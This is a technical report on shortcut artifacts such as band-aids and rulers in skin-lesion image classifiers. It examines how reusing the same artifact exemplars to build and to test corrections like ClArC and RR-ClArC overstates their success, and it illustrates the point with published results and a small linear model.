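# Template leakage: testing a shortcut correction on the artifact images it was built from

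## What are artifact exemplars, and how do corrections use them?

The ISIC (International Skin Imaging Collaboration) 2019 dataset holds 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes, and researchers use it to train and test classifiers for skin cancer. Many of the photographs also show a ruler next to the lesion, an ink mark from a dermatologist's pen, or a brightly coloured patch or band-aid. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) report in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that band-aids tend to appear near benign lesions, and rulers and skin markings near malignant ones. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) report in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that coloured band-aids occur only in the melanocytic nevus (common mole) class, which is benign and the largest class. A classifier can therefore reduce its training error by counting a band-aid as evidence for a mole. If a patient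 has a band-aid next to a melanoma, the same rule pushes the prediction towards benign.

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid bearing on the task. An *artifact* is something visible in an image that is irrelevant to the task but can serve as a shortcut, such as a ruler, a band-aid, a black frame, or a timestamp. Some artifacts have no outline, such as the slight change in brightness that comes with a different scanner. Anders and colleagues call a model that depends on such things a Clever Hans predictor, after the Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

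A *correction* is any change to a model or its training meant to stop it from using the artifact. Many corrections start from *exemplars*, which are concrete examples of the artifact, such as a cut-out band-aid, a mask that traces its outline, or a whole photograph with a band-aid in it. An exemplar pasted into many different images is a *template*, and exemplars that share a design, such as one make of ruler or one shape of black frame, form a *style*. Testing a correction usually requires exemplars too, because the usual test is to paste artifacts into clean images. If the same exemplars are used to build and test the correction, the test partly measures recognition of those exemplars. This report calls that overlap *template leakage*, as the literature has no established term for it.

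### The artifact as a direction

A neural network processes an image in layers. A chosen layer with m neurons represents the image as a list of m numbers, called its activations and written a. The remaining layers, often called the head, turn this list into a prediction. In a convolutional network, each neuron produces a map with one value for each position in the image. Pahde and colleagues keep only the largest value in each map, so that a band-aid counts the same wherever it appears.

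A *concept activation vector* (CAV) is a direction in this m-dimensional space that separates images with the artifact from images without it. To fit one, a researcher collects a set of each kind, runs both sets through the network as far as the chosen layer, and records the activations. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) traces this standard method to the work that introduced CAVs. The classifier has a flat boundary, w·a + b = 0, and the CAV is its weight vector w, which is perpendicular to the boundary. Most researchers use a support vector machine, a classifier trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets.

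A simpler estimator subtracts the mean activation of the images without the artifact from the mean activation of the images with it. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) derive it in *Navigating Neural Space* by predicting each activation a from the label t (1 for artifact, 0 for none), whereas a classifier predicts t from the activations. The least-squares solution is cov(a, t) / var(t). When a fraction p of the images has the artifact, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference of the two means and the variance of t is p(1 − p), so the solution equals the difference of means.

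The two estimates can point in different directions because a classifier can improve by using information unrelated to the artifact. Take a layer with two neurons. The artifact raises the first activation by one unit and leaves the second alone, so the true direction is (1, 0). An unrelated feature, such as skin tone, moves both activations up and down together. Over many images this movement averages out, and the difference of means comes close to (1, 0). The classifier can sort the images better by subtracting some of the second activation from the first, since that cancels the shared movement. For a first weight of 1, Pahde and colleagues derive the best second weight as −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ), where τ is the angle of the shared movement, which has variance 1, and σ² is the variance of the remaining noise. With τ at 45 degrees and σ² at 0.1, the second weight is about −0.83, and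 the weight vector points about 40 degrees away from the artifact's direction. Rescaling an activation also changes the two estimates in opposite ways. Multiplying it by 1,000 multiplies its entry in the difference of means by 1,000 but divides its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by 1,000.

In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues measured the gap by adding the artifact to images themselves and comparing the average change in a VGG-16 network's activations with each CAV. On three datasets, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 for the difference of means and below 0.6 for all the classifier-based vectors. A classifier's weight vector is still better for detecting whether an image contains the artifact, but a correction requires the direction in which the artifact moves the activations.

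Neither estimator can make up for poorly chosen exemplars. The averaging argument holds only if the unrelated feature varies independently of the artifact in the collected images. Anders and colleagues had this problem with ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They wanted a CAV for the rounded picture corners in some images of the class "stole", but every image with rounded corners also showed the same person in the same blue stole. Their correction removed the corners at one layer, but at a deeper layer it mostly removed the stole, the object the classifier was supposed to recognise.

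### Class Artifact Compensation

Anders and colleagues built a family of corrections on CAVs and named it Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. Its projective form edits the activations while the model is making predictions and needs no further training. Let v be the CAV scaled to length one, and z the mean activation of artifact-free images. The correction replaces a by

a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − z).

The number vᵀ(a − z) measures how far the image lies from an average clean image along v. Multiplying it by v gives a vector, which the correction subtracts. If an image scores 7 along v and the clean average is 2, the correction subtracts 5v and the image ends up at 2. Every other image also ends up at 2, with or without a band-aid, so differences along v can no longer affect the head's output. Components at right angles to v don't change.

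This works cleanly if v represents only the artifact. Anders and colleagues explicitly assume that all other concepts lie at right angles to v and that clean images hardly vary along it. When valid information also lies along v, the projection deletes it, and the damage can be slight or severe. Dreyer and colleagues hid an artifact in the least significant bits of ISIC images and applied the projective correction to several networks. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.2% to 75.1% for VGG-16 and from 84.2% to 19.7% for EfficientNet-B0. A later "reactive" variant limits the harm by projecting only images that meet a condition, such as the CAV detecting the artifact in them.

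The augmentive form instead adds the artifact component to the activations of randomly chosen images from all classes during extra training, or fine-tuning. The formula is the same, except that z is now the mean activation of images *with* the artifact, so the edit moves an image to where artifact images lie. Once moles and melanomas carry the band-aid component equally often, it no longer helps to predict the class, and training reduces the head's weight on it. The layers up to the edited one stay frozen because the artifact's direction would otherwise drift during training. Fine-tuning lets the head adapt and find other evidence, whereas projection only suppresses a signal, as Anders and colleagues themselves point out.

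Dreyer and colleagues added a third member of the family, Right Reason ClArC or RR-ClArC, which leaves the activations alone and changes the training objective. To the usual classification loss it adds a weighted penalty:

L = (∇f(a) · v)²,

where f is the head and ∇f(a) its gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each activation changes. The dot product with v gives the rate at which the output changes when the activations move a little in the artifact's direction. Squaring it penalises sensitivity of either sign, and the loss is smallest when a nudge along v leaves the output where it was.

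The gradient is computed for a particular output, so the penalty can be applied to only one class. Dreyer and colleagues used this on ImageNet after pasting timestamps into images of the tench, a fish. Digits are irrelevant to identifying a tench but useful for identifying a digital clock, and the projective and augmentive forms lowered accuracy on the digital clock and similar classes. RR-ClArC, with the penalty set for the tench alone, preserved that accuracy. Like the other forms, however, RR-ClArC depends on v, and a CAV that points in the wrong direction makes the network insensitive to the wrong feature.

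### Masks and edited training images

Other corrections use exemplars without fitting a direction. One group penalises attention to the artifact's pixels. The best-known method, Right for the Right Reasons, uses a mask m for each affected training image, equal to 1 on the artifact and 0 elsewhere. It computes the gradient of the log prediction with respect to every pixel, multiplies it by the mask, and adds the square to the loss. The masks take a lot of work to draw, and they make little sense for an artifact without an outline. When Dreyer and colleagues brightened hand X-rays of one age group, the mask had to cover the whole image. The method left VGG-16's accuracy on brightened test images unchanged at 49.8%, while RR-ClArC raised it to 77.7%. Anders and colleagues doubt the approach more generally, because earlier work had shown that a model can be manipulated to produce almost any attention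 map without changing its predictions. Penalising the map therefore does not guarantee a change in what the model uses.

The remaining approach is to edit the training images and retrain the model. An editor can cut the artifact out of an affected photograph and paste it into images of all classes, which breaks its link with the diagnosis. In the simplest version, each pixel becomes (1 − α) times the original plus α times the artifact, where α is zero outside the cut-out. Alternatively, the editor can copy the affected images and paint over the artifact with noise or some other pattern. Pasting in is often easier than painting out, because an opaque object hides whatever is beneath it. Deleting all the affected images would be easier still, but it would also discard the valid lesions they show.

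### The insertion test

Accuracy on ordinary test images is a poor measure of whether a correction has worked. In ISIC, band-aids appear with moles in both the training and test images, so a model that uses the band-aids scores higher for doing so. Anders and colleagues note that a successful correction should even lower the measured accuracy, which makes it hard to distinguish from one that has merely disrupted the network.

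An *insertion test* avoids the problem by deliberately breaking the link between the artifact and the diagnosis. The tester pastes the artifact into copies of test images that lack it, then runs the model on both versions. The lesion and its correct diagnosis are the same in each pair, so any difference in output must come from the insertion. Papers call the edited copies a poisoned, biased or attacked test set. The artifact may be a cut-out from a real photograph or something a program draws, such as a timestamp.

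The most common test compares accuracy on clean copies of the images with accuracy on copies that contain the artifact. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to 20% of the melanoma images in ISIC and trained a ResNet-50 network on the result. The network classified 87% of clean test images correctly, but only 28% when every test image had the circle. The share of other lesions it labelled melanoma rose from 2% to 85%. A correction that works should recover most of the lost accuracy and leave accuracy on clean images roughly unchanged.

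Accuracy stays the same if an artifact changes ten predictions in a hundred from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. The share of images whose prediction differs between the two copies reflects all 20 changes, and measuring it requires no diagnostic labels. It doesn't reflect changes in the model's confidence that leave the prediction the same.

Another measure is how much of the prediction comes from the artifact. Layer-wise relevance propagation redistributes the model's output score backwards through the layers, in proportion to what each neuron contributed, until every pixel has a share. The tester then adds up the shares that fall on the artifact. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues trained VGG-16 on ISIC images with timestamps on some of the melanomas, and 62% of the relevance fell on the timestamp. RR-ClArC reduced this to 55% with a CAV from a support vector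 machine, and to 26% with one from the difference of means. The result depends on using a mask that covers the right part of the artifact. For instance, the networks responded mainly to the border of the black circle, so a mask over the whole area would have been a poor match.

The TCAV score (the T stands for "testing") is the fraction of artifact images for which moving the activations a small step along v raises the output for a given class. A score near 0.5 means no consistent influence, and papers often report the distance from 0.5. Because the score counts only the sign of the effect, a trivial effect that is positive in every image gets the maximum score of 1. Correlated features can also make the score misleading. Gupta and Narayanan describe an objection by Goyal and colleagues, who consider a dataset in which vertical lines are red and horizontal lines are green. A model that has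 learned only the orientation of the lines can still get a high score for colour.

Some artifacts vary so much between photographs that no single cut-out can represent them. For coloured band-aids, Anders and colleagues therefore used the CAV, a direction in activation space, in place of an image template. They inserted the artifact by adding the CAV to the activations. Doing this at a late layer of their uncorrected ISIC classifier raised the average probability of the mole class from 0.51 to 0.94.

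A single set of artifact photographs can supply everything these methods and tests require. A CAV fitted to the photographs yields a heatmap of the artifact's location. Thresholding the heatmap gives a mask, which marks the pixels to cut and paste. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues note that such masks can be used both as input to a correction and to copy the artifact into clean images to measure a model's sensitivity to it.

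| Procedure | What the exemplars supply |
|---|---|
| Projective ClArC | The direction v; artifact-free images supply the reference point z |
| Augmentive ClArC | The direction v and the mean activation of artifact images |
| RR-ClArC | The direction v |
| Mask penalty | A mask for each affected training image |
| Retraining on edited images | Cut-outs to paste in, or the regions to paint over |
| Insertion test: accuracy and switched predictions | Templates to paste into clean test images, or a CAV to add to their activations |
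| Insertion test: relevance share | A mask of the inserted artifact |
| Insertion test: TCAV score | The direction v and a set of artifact images |

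## Where do the same exemplars enter both the correction and the test?

Template leakage comes in degrees. Suppose a researcher has a photograph of a mole with a blue band-aid beside it, cuts out the band-aid, and builds a correction with the cut-out. The test can then stay very close to that cut-out or move away from it. From closest to loosest:

1. The test pastes the same cut-out at the same place and size. The artifact's pixels are identical, and only the skin around them is new.
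2. The test moves, rotates or rescales the cut-out. The pixels change, but the colour, texture and outline don't, and moving the cut-out hardly affects a CAV that disregards position.
3. The test uses a different cut-out from the same photograph, such as a second band-aid or another stretch of the same ruler. The two cut-outs share their lighting, focus and camera.
4. The test uses a different photograph of the same style, such as another blue band-aid of the same make.
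5. The test uses a new style, but the same program pastes it in. Both sets then carry the same traces of editing, such as a hard edge or a missing shadow, and a direction fitted to pasted images can partly represent those traces.

Splitting the photographs into training and test images prevents none of this, because the overlap lies in the artifact and not in the background.

Some experiments deliberately create a shortcut by inserting an artifact into the training images of one class. The training and test images must then overlap to some extent, because the test must contain something the network relies on. If the network relies on one particular string of text, a different string might not affect it even without a correction. Leakage depends instead on the overlap between the test and the exemplars used to build the correction.

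The exemplars can also enter the test through the CAV, in two less visible ways. First, if a heatmap from the CAV determines which pixels go into the test images, the test omits any part of the artifact that the CAV doesn't respond to. Second, a researcher can use the CAV to score the result, which creates an overlap even when no pixels are reused. A correction such as RR-ClArC trains the network to be insensitive to the direction v, and a TCAV score along v measures whether it is.

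### One drawn artifact throughout

In *Reveal to Revise* (2023), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues describe a cycle of finding a shortcut, labeling and locating the artifact, correcting the network, and testing it. They used 80% of the ISIC 2019 images to train networks and to find and correct shortcuts, 10% to choose settings, and 10% for the test. To create a shortcut, they inserted a short "Clever Hans" text into 10% of the melanoma images, with random size, position and rotation. For the test, they inserted the text into every test image. The test therefore used separate photographs but the same text, moved and rotated.

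An uncorrected ResNet-18 classified 89.5% of the original test images correctly, and 35.6% with the text inserted. Pahde and colleagues tried each correction, fine-tuning the last layers for ten epochs. The mask penalty (Right for the Right Reasons) raised accuracy on images with the text to 75.7%. A related penalty, which measures the importance of the masked pixels in the forward pass instead of through the gradient, raised it to 59.4%, and augmentive ClArC raised it to 45.3%. Projective ClArC lowered it slightly, to 34.4%. The ranking depended on the network. Augmentive ClArC did best on EfficientNet-B0, raising accuracy from 30.2% to 79.4%, while on VGG-16 no method got above 32.4%.

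The test was easy because it used the same text from which Projective ClArC's direction was computed, yet ResNet-18 still misclassified about two thirds of the images. The cause must therefore lie in the method or its settings, such as a poorly aligned direction or an unsuitable layer, rather than in an unfamiliar font. For VGG-16, Pahde and colleagues suggest that the text's signal was too strong, and that fine-tuning only the last layer was not enough for the network to learn another strategy.

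A pass has more possible explanations than a failure. ResNet-18's score could have risen to 75.7% because the network stopped relying on overlaid text in general, or only because it stopped relying on the specific text used to build the correction. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, so the pass shows that the correction had an effect but gives little evidence of how far that effect extends.

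The text could also have entered the correction through the choice of settings. Pahde and colleagues chose the penalty's strength and the layer for ClArC by performance on the validation images, but they do not report whether those images contained the text. If the images did contain it, the selection favoured settings that work on this particular text.

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues extended the approach to other medical images and created three artifacts themselves. One was the black circle in ISIC described earlier. Another was a timestamp, which they inserted into 10% of the diseased images in HyperKvasir, a collection of 10,662 images of the digestive tract. The third was extra brightness, which they added to 10% of the chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart in CheXpert. In each case they inserted the same kind of artifact into test images of all classes. They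 do not report whether the circle's size or the timestamp's wording and position varied, so the overlap could range from identical pixels to altered copies. Brightness has no cut-out, so the correction and the test share only a rule for changing pixel values.

The table gives their results for a ResNet-50. Each cell shows percent accuracy on clean test images, then on test images with the artifact.

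| Correction | Black circle (ISIC) | Timestamp (HyperKvasir) | Brightness (CheXpert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 / 28 | 97 / 62 | 81 / 44 |
| Mask penalty, exact masks | 84 / 51 | 97 / 82 | not applicable |
| RR-ClArC | 86 / 76 | 97 / 96 | 82 / 79 |
| Projective ClArC | 82 / 59 | 83 / 92 | 72 / 76 |
| Reactive projective ClArC | 87 / 60 | 97 / 92 | 81 / 76 |

RR-ClArC nearly closed the gap for the timestamp and the brightness, and reduced it from 59 points to 10 for the circle. These results are strong for the artifacts as drawn, but they don't show how well the method would work on a timestamp in another typeface or a circle of another shape.

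The two projective rows show another way shared exemplars can help. Plain projection left the network more accurate on images with the timestamp than on images without it, because it also damaged the clean images. The reactive variant avoided most of that damage by editing only some images. If a CAV decides which images to edit, the correction depends on the exemplars for both the direction and the trigger. In the same study, CAVs from ResNet-50 distinguished unseen images with the drawn timestamp from images without it, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.98 and 1.00 at every layer tested. This area is the chance that a random image with the artifact scores higher than a random image without it. The CAVs are therefore a good trigger for this timestamp, but the result doesn't measure how well they detect other timestamps.

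Some clean images also had high CAV scores. The top-scoring examples that Pahde and colleagues show contain natural artifacts resembling the drawn circle and timestamp. But their correction results cover only the artifacts they inserted.

### Real artifacts cut out with a CAV

A test with real band-aids needs cut-outs from photographs. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues used masks from a CAV's heatmaps to crop band-aids from "random artifactual samples" and pasted them into test images. They do not report whether those samples came from the photographs used for the correction or from the test photographs, so it is unclear whether any cut-out was reused.

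The correction and the test located the band-aids by the same method. In the pseudocode for the whole cycle, the same set of masks goes into both the mask-based corrections and the evaluation. Suppose the CAV responds to the coloured middle of a band-aid but not to its pale ends. The penalty then doesn't act on the ends, the cut-out omits them, and the relevance share doesn't count them. A network that switched from relying on the middle to relying on the ends would still do well on all the measures.

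In their VGG-16 results, the mask penalty reduced the share of relevance on the band-aid from 45.5% to 14.3%, but accuracy on images with pasted band-aids rose only from 71.5% to 74.4%, and accuracy on the original images fell from 80.1% to 78.0%. The fall in this mask-based measure therefore doesn't show how many predictions the correction repaired. The small gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the masks missed something, since a pasted band-aid can also lower accuracy by covering part of the lesion.

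On ResNet-18, the mask penalty raised accuracy with pasted band-aids from 76.8% to 77.1%. A tenth of ISIC 2019 is about 2,533 images, so the gain is about eight images. Projective ClArC lowered accuracy to 75.9%, and augmentive ClArC to 76.2%.

The uncorrected networks relied much less on the band-aids than on the drawn text, so the gap between this gain of 0.3 points and the gain of 40.1 points for the text doesn't show that the mask penalty works on drawn artifacts but not on real ones. Inserting the text lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 53.9 points, while pasting in band-aids lowered it by 6.5. The correction had much less accuracy to recover in the second case, and some of the loss may have been unrecoverable because, as Pahde and colleagues point out, a pasted artifact can hide clinically useful features. Also, only one of the networks had trained on images with the text.

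Their experiment on estimating children's ages from hand X-rays suggests the opposite. Many of the images show a lead letter "L" that radiologists use to mark the side of the body. Because the dataset scales all hands to a similar size, the letter looks larger next to a younger child's hand, and a network can use its relative size as a shortcut. Pasting in real markers lowered ResNet-18's score by 9.3 points, and augmentive ClArC recovered 7.8 of them. Inserting the drawn text lowered it by 14.3 points, and the same method recovered only 2.7. So the drawn artifact was not always easier to correct, even when the correction and the test shared a template.

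Pahde and colleagues used a similar procedure in *Navigating Neural Space*. They cut band-aids, rulers and skin markings from "known artifact samples" with automatically computed masks and pasted them into test images. They do not report whether they kept these samples separate from the ones used to compute the CAVs. For band-aids, ResNet-18 stayed at 79% on the pasted images with every type of CAV, and EfficientNet-B0 fell from 82% to 79% with the difference of means. They note that band-aids had little effect on these two networks to begin with, and that evaluation with estimated masks is prone to error.

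In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) pasted artifacts into images for both the correction and the test. The artifact was a "reflection", a bright spot from a lamp, which tends to occur with benign keratosis, a harmless skin growth. They used a CAV from VGG-16 to produce heatmaps of reflections and discarded by hand those that highlighted unrelated areas. To paste a reflection, they multiplied the source photograph by its heatmap h, multiplied the clean photograph by 1 − h, and added the two. They used the same heatmap method and pasting procedure to make the test images and the 1,000 images with reflections from which they fitted the CAV for the correction. They do not report whether the two sets drew on the same reflections.

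Even so, projective ClArC often failed. On images with pasted reflections, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 50.1% to 45.1% and EfficientNet-B0's from 57.9% to 51.7%. EfficientNet-B0's F1 score, which combines how many images of a class the network finds with how often it is right when it names that class, fell from 57.1% to 8.5%. If that score is a plain average over the eight classes, a network that gave every image the same diagnosis and was right for 51.7% of them would also have an F1 of 8.5%. The projection seems to have removed most of the network's ability to tell lesions apart.

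The one apparent success looks weaker under the same check. Projection raised VGG-16's accuracy on images with reflections from 20.1% to 56.8%, but giving every image the same diagnosis would have scored about 52%. F1 rose only from 17.7% to 24.3%, and accuracy on images without pasted reflections fell from 79.5% to 63.8%.

Bareeva and colleagues also tested a closer overlap, using computer-rendered birds of two classes. They placed a green box in a third of the training images of one class and changed those images' labels to the other class, so that the box indicated the wrong class. The box was always in the same position relative to the bird. They fitted the CAV to 1,000 images with this box and 1,000 without it, then tested on images with the same box. Projection reduced VGG-16's accuracy on these images from 27.3% to 0% and EfficientNet-B0's from 6.1% to 3.0%. Because the box was the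 same, a change of exemplar can't explain these failures.

On ResNet-18, the projection raised accuracy on images with the box from 12.1% to 100% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 98.8% to 40.1%. The direction overlapped with features of the second class of bird, and the projection pushed many of those birds into the first class. Every test image with the box showed a bird of the first class, so those images could not reveal this error. When a detector limited the projection to images that seemed to contain the box, accuracy was 97.0% with the box and 97.6% without it.

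For the skin images, the detector and the direction came from different data. Bareeva and colleagues trained the detector on photographs with real artifacts, not pasted ones. For reflections in VGG-16, it was 93.4% accurate on held-out images. But when the detector switched the correction on and off for the pasted test images, the network reached only 27.6%, against 56.8% when the projection applied to every image. Bareeva and colleagues explain that an inaccurate condition can leave the correction off when it is needed. The results would be consistent with a detector that recognises photographed reflections but misses many pasted ones, though the paper doesn't give its detection rate on pasted images. If so, the detector, which overlapped less with the test than the direction did, also carried over to it less well.

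The tests on unaltered images with real artifacts are too small to support strong conclusions. The accuracies all match multiples of 1/56 after rounding, which suggests a set of 56 photographs. If so, one photograph changes the accuracy by 1.8 percentage points.

### Scoring along the penalised direction

RR-ClArC's penalty and the TCAV score both depend on ∇f(a) · v, the network's sensitivity along the CAV. The penalty squares this value, and the score measures how often it is positive. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer and colleagues write both formulas with the same direction. They report that RR-ClArC produced better TCAV scores than the other methods, which they attribute to the explicit penalty on sensitivity. Such a score checks whether training reduced the sensitivity it penalised, but it is much weaker evidence that the network has stopped using the artifact.

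For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the artifact raises both activations by 1. Its true direction is then (1, 1), but suppose the CAV is (1, 0). The head adds the two activations, so the artifact raises the output by 2. The penalty drives the weight on the first activation to zero. Sensitivity along the CAV is now zero, but the artifact still raises the output by 1 through the second activation. If the artifact still predicts the label in the training images, training can increase the second weight to 2. The artifact then raises the output by 2 again, while the sensitivity along the CAV stays at zero.

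*Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, the medical extension, reports a similar result for RR-ClArC on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Sensitivity along the CAV fell to 0.00 for all three artifacts, from 1.47 for the black circle, 0.45 for the timestamp, and 0.38 for the brightness. Accuracy on images with the artifact changed little, rising from 27% to 31% for the circle and from 25% to 31% for the brightness, and staying at 42% for the timestamp. Clean accuracy was between 80% and 93%, so the networks still depended heavily on the artifacts. For the circle, the mask penalty left sensitivity higher, at 0.24, but raised accuracy on images with the artifact to 59%.

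The results of Dreyer and colleagues show a milder version of this. For the artifact hidden in the least significant bits of ISIC images, VGG-16 had a TCAV score of 0.49 after RR-ClArC, close to the ideal of 0.5, but its accuracy was 57.0% with the artifact and 74.3% without it. ResNet-18 had a worse TCAV score, 0.76, but a smaller accuracy gap, with 71.2% with the artifact and 78.5% without it. Ranking the two corrected networks by how close their TCAV scores are to 0.5 therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by accuracy gap.

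*Navigating Neural Space* avoided this circularity by taking the direction for the TCAV score from the test images themselves. For each test image x, Pahde and colleagues made a copy x′ with the artifact inserted and used the change in activations, a(x′) − a(x), as the direction. A correction therefore can't get a perfect score merely by suppressing its own CAV. For VGG-16 on hand X-rays with added brightness, RR-ClArC with the difference of means reduced the gap between the TCAV score and 0.5 from 0.29 to 0.14. Accuracy on the brightened images rose from 50% to 75%, close to the 78% on clean images.

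The new direction doesn't remove every problem with the score. On ISIC images with a drawn timestamp, a CAV from logistic regression had the best distance, 0.07, but accuracy with the timestamp was only 37%. The difference of means had a worse distance, 0.10, but an accuracy of 69%. The score still counts only the sign of each effect. The directions also come from inserted artifacts, so they reflect whatever those artifacts share with the ones used to build the correction.

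This kind of overlap can also affect how the CAV itself is measured. Bareeva and colleagues compared CAVs fitted to real artifact photographs with CAVs fitted to clean images and copies of them with pasted artifacts. They judged both by their cosine similarity to the change in activations that pasting causes, which they measured on image pairs from the pasted sets. When the CAV is a difference of means, this test favours the CAV from pasted images by construction. That CAV is the mean activation of the copies minus the mean activation of the originals, which equals the average of the same changes used to judge it.

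The CAVs from pasted images scored higher than those from real photographs. For reflections in VGG-16 the difference was small, 0.92 against 0.89. For band-aids in EfficientNet-B0, the CAV from pasted images scored 0.45 and the one from real photographs scored −0.08, which means the real-photograph CAV was almost at right angles to the effect of pasting in a band-aid. One possible reason is that photographs with band-aids differ from other photographs in unrelated ways, which distorted the CAV. If so, the pasted images give the better direction for a correction. Another possible reason is that the network responds differently to pasted and photographed band-aids. The pasted images would then give a direction that suits the insertion test better than it suits real patients' photographs.

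## Why does reuse make a correction look better than it is?

Every band-aid shares some features with other band-aids, such as straight edges, and has some of its own, such as a particular blue or a crease. A correction can cancel the effect of a band-aid it was built from by acting on the shared features, the individual ones, or both. Only the shared features carry over to the next patient's band-aid, but a test that reuses the original images can give the same good result in all three cases.

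### A small linear model

The model below is this reference's own illustration. Its numbers are calculations, not measurements on any network.

Suppose that pasting template t into an image changes the activations at some layer by

dₜ = c + eₜ.

The vector c is the same for every template and has length 1. The vector eₜ is specific to template t and has length s. All these vectors are at right angles to one another. Each template causes the same change in every photograph. The head's output rises by one unit for each unit of activation along c and doesn't respond to the eₜ, so without a correction every template raises the output by 1.

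A researcher now uses K templates to build a projective correction, which moves every image to the same position along the CAV. The CAV is a difference of means, so with enough images it points along the mean shift d̄ = c + ē, where ē is the average of the K template-specific parts. Each part adds s²/K² to the squared length of ē, for a total of s²/K, so the squared length of d̄ is 1 + s²/K.

The projection removes the component of a shift d that lies along d̄ and leaves

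d − d̄ (d · d̄) / (1 + s²/K).

For a template in the set, the shared vector c contributes 1 to the product d · d̄, and the overlap between eₜ and its own share of ē contributes s²/K. The sum equals the denominator, so the projection subtracts exactly one d̄ and leaves eₜ − ē. This remainder contains no c, and the effect on the output is 0 for any s and K.

The specific part of a new template is at right angles to ē, so the product d · d̄ is only 1. The projection subtracts d̄ / (1 + s²/K), and the effect that remains along c is

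1 − 1 / (1 + s²/K) = s² / (K + s²).

| Templates used (K) | Effect left, reused template | Effect left, new template, s² = 1 | Effect left, new template, s² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 0% | 17% | 44% |
| 20 | 0% | 5% | 17% |

A test on reused templates gives a perfect result in every row, so it can't distinguish between corrections built from one template and corrections built from 20. With one template, the CAV is a mixture of c and e₁. The reused template lies entirely along that mixture, while a new template lies only partly along it.

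The percentages refer to the head's output, not to accuracy. Suppose an artifact raises the melanoma score by 6 points, and a benign mole scores 2 points below the threshold for melanoma without it. If the correction leaves 17% of the effect, the artifact raises the score by about 1 point and the prediction stays correct. If it leaves 50%, the score rises by 3 points and the network wrongly predicts melanoma. The same remaining effect can therefore reduce accuracy a lot on one set of images and not at all on another.

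### Many exemplars from few styles

Exemplars often come in groups, such as several photographs of the same make of ruler. To model this, let the shift be c plus a style part, shared by all objects of one style, plus an object part, specific to each object. The style and object parts each have a squared length of 1. The researcher has 50 exemplars, 25 from each of two styles.

The average of the two style parts has squared length 1/2, and the average of the 50 object parts has squared length 1/50, so the squared length of the mean shift is 1 + 1/2 + 1/50 = 1.52. To find the effect left, we again divide the overlap with the mean shift by the mean shift's squared length and subtract the result from 1.

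| Test exemplar | Overlap with the mean shift | Effect left |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 50 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/50 = 1.52 | 0% |
| New object of a known style | 1 + 1/2 = 1.50 | 1.3% |
| New style | 1 | 34% |

After the correction, a ruler of a third make still keeps about one-third of its effect. Holding out photographs doesn't reveal this because it changes only the background, so the remaining effect stays at 0%. Holding out individual objects raises it to only 1.3%, which looks like good evidence that the correction generalises.

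Collecting more rulers of the same two styles hardly helps, because at least 33% of the effect will remain for a new style. If each ruler is a different style, four rulers leave 33% of the effect, ten leave 17%, and 50 leave 4%.

Statisticians call the underlying mistake pseudoreplication, treating observations as independent when they are not. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in a further 36%. Just as repeated measurements of one animal don't show how much animals differ, 25 photographs of one make of ruler don't show how much rulers differ between makes.

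Unequal group sizes can hide the problem further. Suppose 45 of the 50 exemplars come from one style and 5 from the other. The squared length of the mean shift is now 1.84. New objects of the common style are slightly overcorrected, with −3% of their effect remaining, while new objects of the rare style keep 40%. If the held-out objects have the same nine-to-one mix, the average remaining effect is 1.1%, which would look excellent despite the 40% left in the rare style.

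The pasting program can act like a style too. Suppose the traces of editing add another part, with squared length 1, to all pasted artifacts but to no photographed ones. With many varied templates, the object parts average out and the squared length of the mean shift approaches 2. A new pasted template overlaps fully with this shift, so the correction removes all of its effect, but it removes only 50% of the effect of an artifact that was really in front of the camera. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, describes a similar problem with cameras and other equipment: if one device collects both the training and the test data, the test can't show whether a model has learned the device's characteristics.

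### Where real networks depart from the model

Reused templates always have zero effect in the model, but they often still have some effect in real networks. For example, projection left ResNet-18 at about 34% accuracy on images with the reused text in *Reveal to Revise*.

One cause is a CAV that points in the wrong direction. As described earlier, a classifier's weight vector can include unrelated features, such as skin tone. Suppose this adds a component with squared length q to the CAV, at right angles to everything else in the model. The effects left become

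- reused template: q / (1 + s²/K + q)
- new template: (s²/K + q) / (1 + s²/K + q).

With K = 5, s² = 1 and q = 1, a reused template keeps 45% of its effect and a new one keeps 55%. With an exact direction, they keep 0% and 17%. The gap between reused and new templates is therefore smaller with q = 1, at 9 points instead of 17, even though the correction works less well on both. A small gap is evidence of a good correction only if reused templates also keep little of their effect.

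The timestamp experiment in *Navigating Neural Space* shows how much the direction matters. Pahde and colleagues found that an uncorrected VGG-16 was 82% accurate on clean images and 28% accurate on images with the timestamp, a gap of 54 points. RR-ClArC reduced the gap to 45 points (81% and 36%) when the CAV came from a support vector machine, and to 11 points (80% and 69%) when it came from the difference of means. The better direction helped less on EfficientNet-B0, where the gap fell only from 32 points to 25. The test favoured the correction because both used the same kind of drawn timestamp, but even such a test can reveal a large remaining effect.

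When a direction is imperfect, reuse can also reverse the ranking of two corrections. With s² = 1 again, suppose correction A uses one template and has an exact direction, while correction B uses 20 templates but its CAV has an unrelated component with q = 0.2. On their own templates, A leaves 0% of the effect and B leaves 16%. On new templates, A leaves 50% and B leaves 20%, so a benchmark that reuses templates would rank A first even though B works better on new ones.

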